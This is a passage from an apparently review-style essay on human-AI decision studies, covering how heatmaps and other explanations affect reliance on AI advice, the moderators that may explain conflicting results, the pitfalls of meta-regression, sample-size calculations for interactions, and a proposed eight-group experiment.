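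Experts can also judge an explanation against their own reading of an image. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnoses. The radiographers marked any abnormality themselves, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then saw the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. On abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time, although they agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations.

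The better a heatmap matched a radiographer's own marks, the more the radiographer trusted the AI (a correlation of 0.52 or 0.58, depending on the method). Agreement with the AI's verdict correlated less strongly with trust (0.31 or 0.37). Judging the AI by its heatmaps could therefore lead an expert to trust it less than its verdicts justify. But the study included only experts, and all of them saw the heatmaps, so it did not measure whether showing heatmaps changes trust or whether that effect depends on expertise. The radiographers also rarely said that the AI's feedback would change their minds.

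### Ability at the task

A person can be good at a task without being an expert. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 people reference photographs of several bird species and asked them to identify 12 birds, before and after seeing the AI's answer. The AI identified seven correctly. One group saw only its answer, and the other three also saw either highlighted pixels, two similar images, or similar images with highlights.

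| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted pixels | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar images with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw similar images, with or without highlights, abandoned their own right answers more often than people who saw only the AI's advice (the 95% interval for the loss of self-reliance runs from 1.0 to 24.6 points). They also adopted right advice more often than people who saw highlighted pixels. The AI was wrong on five of the twelve birds, and at that error rate the two tendencies largely cancelled out. No display improved accuracy noticeably more than advice alone.

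Casolin and colleagues then divided participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. Reliance differed between similar images and highlighted pixels only in the more accurate group, and the evidence was weak. The 90% interval for the difference was 1.6 to 28.6 points for adopting right advice and 0.9 to 21.8 points for abandoning right answers. The effect of explanation type may depend on ability, but the researchers analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the effects differed.

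The less able group may also have reacted to the images in the same way, but the analysis could have missed it. Someone whose first answer is right for four of twelve birds will get wrong advice on only one or two of those four. When a person had no relevant cases, the researchers entered a score of 50%, which makes the differences between displays look smaller.

In a second task, participants had to predict the AI's answers from the explanations. When the AI was wrong, their predictions were 33.6 points more accurate with good similar images than with good pixel highlights. The similar images therefore made the AI's errors easier to predict, although in the first task they made people more likely to accept those errors. These results fit Buçinca and colleagues' warning that proxy tasks and real decisions can conflict, but the second task had only four birds.

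### Whether knowledge protects people from misleading explanations

The evidence only partly supports the idea that experts are safe from misleading explanations because they can see what is wrong with them. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, experts kept more of their right answers than non-experts did, and they kept the most when the images contradicted the AI. But when three images all showed the species the AI had named, experts usually gave up the right answer.

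Knowledge may even make such an explanation more convincing. A beginner may be unable to tell whether three photographs show the same species, but an expert can see that they do and may take this as evidence that the AI knows the species. The weak results for able participants in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues are consistent with this. Heatmaps also did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI, as described in the section on error rates.

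Expertise therefore offers some protection from wrong advice, mainly because experts start with more right answers and keep them more often. It is much less clear that expertise protects them from an explanation that makes wrong advice look sound. To measure that, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same wrong advice with and without the explanation, using birds that beginners can often identify alone. Otherwise, beginners would have few right answers to lose, and a misleading explanation could do them little measurable harm.

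### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person likes effortful thinking, as measured by questionnaire. People who score high should find checking an explanation less of a burden, so explanations might reduce their overreliance most. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found signs of the opposite. They reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people approved loans or screened job applicants with an AI's advice and confidence score. One group in each experiment saw how much each feature had counted in that case, and the other saw a more general explanation, such as rules.

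When the AI was right, its confidence predicted people's accuracy better than the type of explanation did. The published coefficients correspond to roughly these shares of right decisions:

| AI's confidence | General account | Features of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

High AI confidence almost tripled the odds of a right decision, while showing the features of the case raised them by about half. The advantage of the feature display was about the same at both levels of confidence (interaction p = 0.73). It is unclear how much people used the confidence score, because an AI tends to be confident about easy cases, and people would probably have got more of those right even without its help.

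The effect of the explanation type depended on people's need for cognition when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low (p = 0.041). The feature display reduced overreliance from 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to 24% among those with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that people who like to think may work harder on the explanation and persuade themselves to accept the wrong answer.

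That is possible, but the result is fragile. It rests on 133 decisions, or about 33 for each combination of trait and display. The percentages also don't match the published coefficients, which for hiring imply a fall from about 81% to 62% and a rise from about 67% to 80%, though the direction is the same in both. Everyone saw some explanation, so the interaction concerns which type suits which people and is no reason yet to withhold explanations from thoughtful people.

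### Answering before the advice appears

In a one-step procedure, people see the case and the AI's advice together and answer once. In a two-step procedure, they answer first, see the advice, and answer again. The two-step procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. Other forms of cognitive forcing delay the advice or make people ask for it.

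Earlier research suggested that people overrely on an AI less when they answer before seeing its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this two-step process reduced overreliance more than a simple explanation did. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Not All Trust is the Same*, which varied both the procedure and the explanation. The 298 participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants answered in one step and half in two, and about half of each group saw the three most important features listed and highlighted.

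Participants accepted wrong advice *more* often in the two-step procedure (p = 0.001). The odds were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would have accepted 40% of the wrong advice in one step would accept about 51% in two. The increase did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the increase could depend partly on the particular students those predictions were about.

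The procedure did change the effect of explanations on reported trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Advice with explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Explanation effect | −0.16 | +0.14 |

The explanation's effect on trust depends on the procedure (interaction p < 0.01), and the shift of 0.30 points is about half a standard deviation. Two teams could therefore test the same highlights on the same task and report opposite effects on trust if one used the one-step procedure and the other used the two-step procedure. Both might also report no effect, because a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that neither effect on its own is clearly different from zero.

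Spillner and colleagues did not establish why the order matters. People who have already formed an opinion may trust an AI more when its reasons confirm their own. Some evidence for this is that people who reported adequate knowledge of the subject trusted the AI more in two steps, while those who reported little knowledge trusted it more in one.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also requires people to answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. If answering first changes how people treat the advice, these two ratios may describe behaviour that would not occur in a product that shows the advice from the start. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies that use the ratios and studies that collect a single answer, such as the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

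### Explanations that people do not read

People may ignore an explanation even when it is on the screen. Spillner and colleagues examined this in their 2025 analysis of 283 people who did the student task in two steps. Participants saw either no explanation or one presented as highlighted features, a bar chart or text. The groups with no explanation and with highlighted features are the same size as the two-step groups in the 2026 article and appear to consist of the same people, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

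In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation before giving their final answer. The researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the texts and charts. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

That figure probably exaggerates how often people ignored explanations. The instruction appeared with the easiest student, and every participant had already agreed with the AI about that student, so they had little reason to study the explanation. People generally spent about half as long on the screen when the AI agreed with them. Those who answered quickly were no less accurate, so they were probably not just clicking through.

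An unread explanation can make a useful display look useless. Suppose that only a share $u$ of participants use an explanation, that it raises their accuracy by $g$ points, and that it does nothing for the others. The average effect is then

$$\text{average effect} = u \times g$$

If 30% of people use the explanation and gain 10 points, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 3 points. Detecting a 3-point gain as reliably as a 10-point gain takes about 11 times as many people, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gain ((10/3)² ≈ 11). A study just large enough to detect a 10-point gain could easily miss the average gain and report that the explanation did not work.

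The average gain may be even smaller if the explanation also affects people who don't read it. If 30% read it and gain 10 points, while the other 70% feel reassured by its presence and lose 4 points, the average gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points.

Spending more time on an explanation does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. Participants took about four times as long to give a final answer with the text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with the bar chart. They were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer with these two displays. But among people without experience of AI, those shown the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them tell whether the AI was right.

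These comparisons are exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues did not randomly assign participants among all four displays. They added the texts and charts in a second round, which also used a different AI model. The longer times and more frequent switching could therefore have causes other than the form of the explanation.

### Making people engage

If people ignore an explanation, designers could add a prompt that makes them engage with it. Suppose the prompt raises the share of people who use the explanation from 30% to 80%. If everyone who uses it gains 10 points, the average gain rises from 3 to 8 points. If the explanation doesn't help even careful readers, getting more people to use it won't raise the average. A prompt to think may also improve decisions by itself, so researchers would need four groups to separate the effects: explanation only, prompt only, both, and neither.

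In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared more kinds of support but had no such control. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. For each question, they decided alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additional kinds of support:

- a text explanation
- a visual explanation, which marked and labelled the parts of the picture behind the suggestion
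- the AI's confidence, beside an estimate of the participant's own
- a request to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past performance

Participants needed help judging the AI's suggestions, since they were about as likely to switch answers when the AI was wrong as when it was right. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

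It is hard to tell which kinds of support helped. According to the abstract, text explanations improved accuracy, but the results section reports an improvement for visual explanations (p = 0.018) and none for text (p = 0.673). The only significant improvement reported in both came from showing the AI's confidence.

Engagement rose significantly with text explanations (p = 0.049) but not with visual ones (p = 0.776). However, the researchers compared each group's third decision with its first, which people had made without any AI, so the change includes the effects of seeing the AI's suggestion and of thinking about the same question again. Each group had only 18 people, and the two p-values do not show that the two kinds of explanation differ in their effect on engagement.

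The differences between groups were somewhat clearer for trust. People who had to estimate confidence or answer the AI's questions gave lower ratings of trust and comfort than people who read text explanations (p = 0.004 and p = 0.024). Similarly, participants in the earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos liked cognitive forcing less than simple explanations, even though it reduced their overreliance. Trust may therefore fall and decisions improve in studies that force people to engage, while neither may change in studies that only offer an explanation, because few people read it.

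## What it takes to show that a moderator explains the variation

Error rate, severity, expertise and timing could each explain why visual explanations help in one study and not in another. Comparing published studies can't show which is responsible, because the studies tend to differ in several of these at once. A typical online experiment asks laypeople to label easy photographs, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A typical medical experiment uses an AI that usually has a different error rate and asks doctors to read difficult scans, which could kill a patient if misread in a hospital. If heatmaps help only in the first experiment, the reason may be severity, expertise, image difficulty or the error rate.

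### How expertise can pass for severity

Suppose 20 teams have each measured how many percentage points a heatmap adds to accuracy. The figures are invented.

| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | +4 points (8 studies) | +4 points (2 studies) |
| Experts | 0 points (2 studies) | 0 points (8 studies) |
| Average of all studies | +3.2 points | +0.8 points |

The severity of harm has no effect here. Beginners benefit equally at both levels of severity, and experts don't benefit at either. The benefit in the bottom row is three quarters smaller at high severity only because the high-severity studies recruited mostly experts, a problem statisticians call confounding.

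Only the four studies that break the pattern (beginners on serious tasks, experts on harmless ones) make it possible to tell whether expertise or the seriousness of the task mattered. Such studies seem to be scarce. Of the 68 saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed in 2024, 47 used images that laypeople can easily classify, and only eight used images that experts normally classify, six of them medical. Only six studies had domain experts as participants. The mushroom experiments are a useful exception because they gave laypeople a decision that would be dangerous in real life.

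Random assignment within each study doesn't prevent confounding in comparisons between studies. Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for reviews of medical evidence, explains in its handbook that people are randomly assigned to groups within a trial, but not to the trial itself. In its example, bone marrow transplants for leukaemia might succeed more often when the sibling who donates is a certain age. This is probably because the patient's own age affects the outcome and siblings tend to be close in age.

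### Meta-regression

Meta-regression is the usual attempt to separate several conditions statistically. It treats each study as one data point and fits an equation such as

$$d_i = b_0 + b_1 x_i + b_2 z_i + \text{error}$$

in which $d_i$ is the explanation effect in study $i$, $x_i$ might be the AI's error rate and $z_i$ the share of experts among the participants. The coefficient $b_1$ then estimates how the effect changes with the error rate among studies with equally expert participants. In the invented example, such an equation would correctly find that only expertise matters.

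Showing that a moderator explains the variation takes many studies. Cochrane's rule of thumb is at least ten studies per moderator, and more if the studies are unevenly spread. Haag had 33 studies, enough to test three moderators at most. Testing error rate, severity, expertise, image difficulty, task, explanation quality and procedure would require about 70. Testing all seven separately at the usual 5% significance threshold would also give a 30% chance of at least one false discovery if none of them had any effect.

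Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021), in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, checked 81 medical meta-analyses from 2002 and 2012 that used meta-regression. They found at least one of three problems in 57 of them (70%), and only two of those 57 discussed the limitations. Fourteen had too few studies, even though the reviewers required only five per condition instead of ten.

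The most common problem, in 53 of the 81, was using averages to draw conclusions about individuals. Suppose heatmaps help people who know little about AI and hinder people who know a lot, and every study recruits equal numbers of both. Average knowledge is then the same in all studies, so a meta-regression would find no connection between knowledge and the effect of explanations, although the connection is strong within every study.

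The remaining problem could easily arise in research on explanations. A reviewer might measure how hard a task is by the accuracy of the group given advice alone. But the explanation effect is the accuracy of the group that also saw a heatmap minus that same number. If the advice-only group happens to do badly, the task looks hard and the heatmap looks helpful. Geissbühler and colleagues note that in medical trials this kind of overlap can produce a correlation as strong as −0.71 even when the treatment has no effect in any trial. A reviewer could therefore conclude that heatmaps help most in hard tasks even if they have no effect in any task.

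### What studies leave out

Haag tested only two possible moderators, the risk of bias and the type of explanation. He lists others that he could not test, either because most studies had not reported the relevant measures or because the studies were too similar for a comparison: the accuracy of the AI's predictions, the validity of the explanations, the specific explanation method, participants' AI literacy and their trust. The lack of a test for accuracy is a serious gap, because accuracy is a leading candidate for explaining why the studies disagree. Haag found that the type of explanation made no reliable difference, but this does not show whether the other conditions matter.

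He also had to treat all control groups that received AI advice without explanations as one comparison condition, although only some of them saw a confidence score. A heatmap adds less when people already have that score.

Müller's collection has similar gaps. Only nine of the 68 studies (13.2%) varied the AI's accuracy, and 11 gave no information about who their participants were. Researchers also usually combined misses and false alarms. Müller recommends separating them because they affected people very differently in earlier research on visual cues. Only one study, by Famiglini and colleagues (2024), examined domain expertise. The more expert radiologists did better with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones, while the less expert did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with colours that stood for "fracture" or "no fracture".

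Müller included any condition that had changed the results in at least one study, rather than choosing her list in advance, and then looked for other studies that agreed or disagreed. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses but tests them only weakly, since among 68 studies many conditions will appear to matter once by chance. She has published a table that describes each study on 70 variables, including the share of cases on which the AI was wrong. A later reviewer could use the table for a planned test, though nearly half of the studies are missing statistics, which would limit what the test could show.

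Researchers could close much of the gap at almost no cost by reporting a few more numbers:

- the AI's error rate among the cases shown, and what participants were told about it
- how often each group accepted right advice and how often it accepted wrong advice, with standard deviations
- how accurate participants were without help
- what each kind of mistake cost them, or would cost in real life

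The second item would be the most useful. Nearly all experiments on AI advice include both right and wrong advice, so reviewers could compare the effect of explanations in the two cases within each study, then average the differences across studies. Each comparison would involve the same people, AI and severity. Cochrane considers differences within studies more reliable than differences between studies, especially when several studies show the same within-study difference.

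### One significant result and one non-significant result

Even within a single experiment, researchers often test for a moderator in the wrong way. They find a significant effect in one condition but not in the other, and conclude that the condition matters. But the two effects may hardly differ, which could be true of the trust ratings in the first two mushroom experiments.

A significant effect in one condition but not the other is common even when there is no moderator. If a heatmap has the same effect in two conditions, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, exactly one test will be significant half the time. If each has an 80% chance, this still happens 32% of the time. According to the blog Data Colada, mistaking this pattern for evidence of a moderator may be one of the main reasons so many small studies seem to have found an interaction.

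It is also a mistake to conclude that two effects are the same because neither is significant. They may still differ clearly from each other if they point in opposite directions. In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, for example, explanations apparently lowered trust in the one-step procedure and raised it in the two-step procedure. Avoiding either mistake requires testing the difference between the two effects.

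### How many people the test requires

Testing whether an explanation's effect differs between two conditions takes far more people than testing its effect in one. Suppose an explanation improves accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations in one condition and not at all in the other. This size is realistic because Haag found an average effect of 0.09, which is what we would see if half of all settings were like the first condition and half like the second. The experiment needs four groups, with and without the explanation in each condition. The sample size calculation uses two rules explained in the statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

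1. Measure accuracy in standard deviations. With $n$ people per group, the average of one group has a variance of $1/n$.
2. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four group averages. Its variance is $4/n$ and its standard error is $2/\sqrt{n}$.
3. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true value must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. (It takes 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 to get there four times out of five.)
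4. Therefore $0.18 = 2.8 \times 2/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $n = (5.6/0.18)^2 \approx 970$.

The experiment needs about 970 people in each of four groups, or 3,870 in total. Detecting the effect of 0.18 in the first condition alone would take about 480 people in each of two groups.

The required number depends heavily on how much the two effects differ.

| Effect in one condition | Effect in the other | Difference | People per group |
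|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3,870 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 970 |
| 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.36 | 240 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 125 |

A well-funded team could detect a moderator that reverses the effect, but one that only halves it is almost impossible to detect. The number 16 in the blog post's title comes from a case like the first row. If a treatment's effect is 25 points in one half of the population and 15 in the other, the 10-point difference is half the average effect and has twice the standard error, so estimating it with the same precision relative to its size takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

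Typical experiments on explanations are much smaller. Haag's studies had 131 groups, and his participant totals imply an average of roughly 60 to 95 people per group. Groups of that size give an 11% to 14% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18. Psychology has the same problem. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential journals in the field and found a median chance of 18% of detecting an interaction of typical size.

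A small experiment that finds no significant interaction is little evidence that the condition doesn't matter. A significant interaction is also misleading. With 95 people per group, the estimate reaches significance only if chance inflates it to at least 0.40, more than twice the true value of 0.18. A team that plans its next experiment around the inflated estimate will again recruit too few people.

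### More cases per person

Each participant usually judges many cases, which makes their scores more precise, so a study needs fewer people. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on average, and their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An explanation raises accuracy by 2 points in one condition and has no effect in the other.

| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores | The 2 points in standard deviations | People per group |
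|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2 points | 0.18 | 980 |
| 64 | 7.1 points | 0.28 | 390 |
| unlimited | 5.0 points | 0.40 | 200 |

Giving each person four times as many cases cuts the number of people needed by more than half. But no number of cases could bring it below about 200, because people would still differ in ability. The earlier figure of 970 people already accounts for repeated cases if the 0.18 refers to each person's average score, as it does in Haag's analysis. Researchers cannot count 970 people with 16 cases each as 15,520 independent observations.

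The number of images matters as well as the number of people. If everyone judges the same 16 photographs, adding participants gives a more precise estimate for those photographs, but not for photographs in general.

Another way to reduce the number of participants is to have each person do the task at both levels of the moderator, as in the maze experiment on rewards. Differences in ability then largely cancel out. If a person's scores at the two levels correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.18 requires about 480 people in each of two groups, or 970 in total instead of 3,870. But each person does twice as much work. Each person should still be in only one explanation condition, because what someone learns from heatmaps in the first half carries over to the second.

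*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports simulations in which mixed designs increased statistical power by 75%. Registering in advance a specific prediction that the effect disappears completely in one condition increased it by 62%, and registering only the predicted direction increased it by 21%.

### An experiment that could separate the candidates

To find out whether error rate or severity changes the explanation effect, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment, with the same images and the same kind of participants. There would be eight groups, covering every combination of three conditions:

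- **Explanation:** the AI's answer and confidence score, either alone or with a heatmap.
- **Error rate:** the AI is wrong in 10% or 40% of cases.
- **Severity:** each wrong decision costs the participant 1p or 15p of a starting sum.

A miss and a false alarm would carry the same loss, so raising that loss would not change the best threshold for acting. Any effect of severity would then have to come from how people use the advice.

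Each person would judge 80 images, choosing between two answers for each. Sixteen would be test images, the same for everyone, with right advice on eight and wrong advice on the other eight. Researchers would use the other 64 to vary the AI's overall error rate. If the AI made no errors on those, it would be wrong on 8 of 80 images (10%), and if it made 24, it would be wrong on 32 of 80 (40%). Researchers could then compare how the groups respond to the same right and wrong advice.

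This would separate two effects of the error rate that most studies mix up. First, the error rate arithmetically changes the explanation's effect on overall accuracy, even if people react to each piece of advice in the same way. Second, people may become more watchful after seeing many errors, which would change the heatmap's effect on the test images.

Each suspected mechanism predicts a different pattern.

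| Mechanism | Right advice | Wrong advice | Role of error rate and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heatmap persuades people | people accept more | people accept more | accuracy gains most when errors are rare |
| The heatmap reveals errors | no change | people accept less | accuracy gains most when errors are common |
| The heatmap makes checking easier | no change, or people accept more | people accept less | the effect is largest where checking is worthwhile only with the heatmap |
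| Pressure makes people defer to the AI | people accept more when severity is high | people accept more when severity is high | the heatmap has less effect when severity is high |
| People ignore the heatmap | no change | no change | neither matters |

The first two mechanisms are easy to confuse in a study with a single error rate, because both can raise accuracy. Researchers could tell them apart by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. The third mechanism is the hardest to refute, because the effect could grow or shrink with severity depending on how much people check without a heatmap. Researchers would have to measure this checking in a pilot study and register a definite prediction before the main experiment.

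The same 3,870 people, about 480 in each of the eight groups, could be used to test both whether severity changes the explanation effect and whether the error rate does, since each test uses data from everyone. Paying each person what Johnson paid, £5 plus a £4.50 bonus, would cost about £37,000. Testing whether severity changes the explanation effect more when errors are common would take four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

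Johnson's experiment on stakes is a possible starting point because it preregistered the analysis of the performance measures and randomly assigned people to two levels of severity. But it had no explanations and only one error rate, 30%. It was also far too small. Even with heatmap groups of the same size added, about 26 people each, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of explanations differed between the two severity levels by at least about 1.1 standard deviations.

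The software behind the experiment may be more useful than the result. It generates pictures of the invented creatures and lets researchers set how complex or ambiguous the pictures are and which misleading patterns they contain. Researchers could therefore make the images harder without changing anything else, which is impossible when comparing bird photographs with chest X-rays. Johnson plans to use the software to test different types of explanation. Johnson also suggests that the bonus was a crude incentive because it depended on overall accuracy, whereas a loss for each wrong decision would make the stakes of every case clear.

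Researchers could study stakes closer to severe harm than a loss of 15p by having radiologists read scans in a hospital where a second doctor checks every decision. They could randomly switch the heatmap on or off for each radiologist. This would test the heatmap's effect when radiologists are responsible for real patients, but not the effect of the AI's error rate, because the hospital could not make its AI err more often for an experiment.

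Expertise is harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign it. They could run the eight-group experiment with both experts and beginners, using the same images, but the two would still differ in age, education and much else. They could instead train a random half of the beginners to recognise the creatures' symptoms. That would isolate the effect of knowing the task, but a few hours of training wouldn't give beginners the expertise that comes from years of practice.

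Several laboratories could also share the work. If ten teams each recruited about 390 people and followed the same registered plan, they would reach the required total, and each could use a different task, such as classifying mushrooms, birds or X-rays. Severity and error rate would vary within every laboratory, so differences between the tasks could not be mistaken for effects of severity or error rate. If the explanation effect shrank with severity in nearly all ten laboratories, severity would be a convincing moderator. If it shrank with severity for X-rays but grew for mushrooms, the next experiment would have to test which feature of the task reverses the effect.
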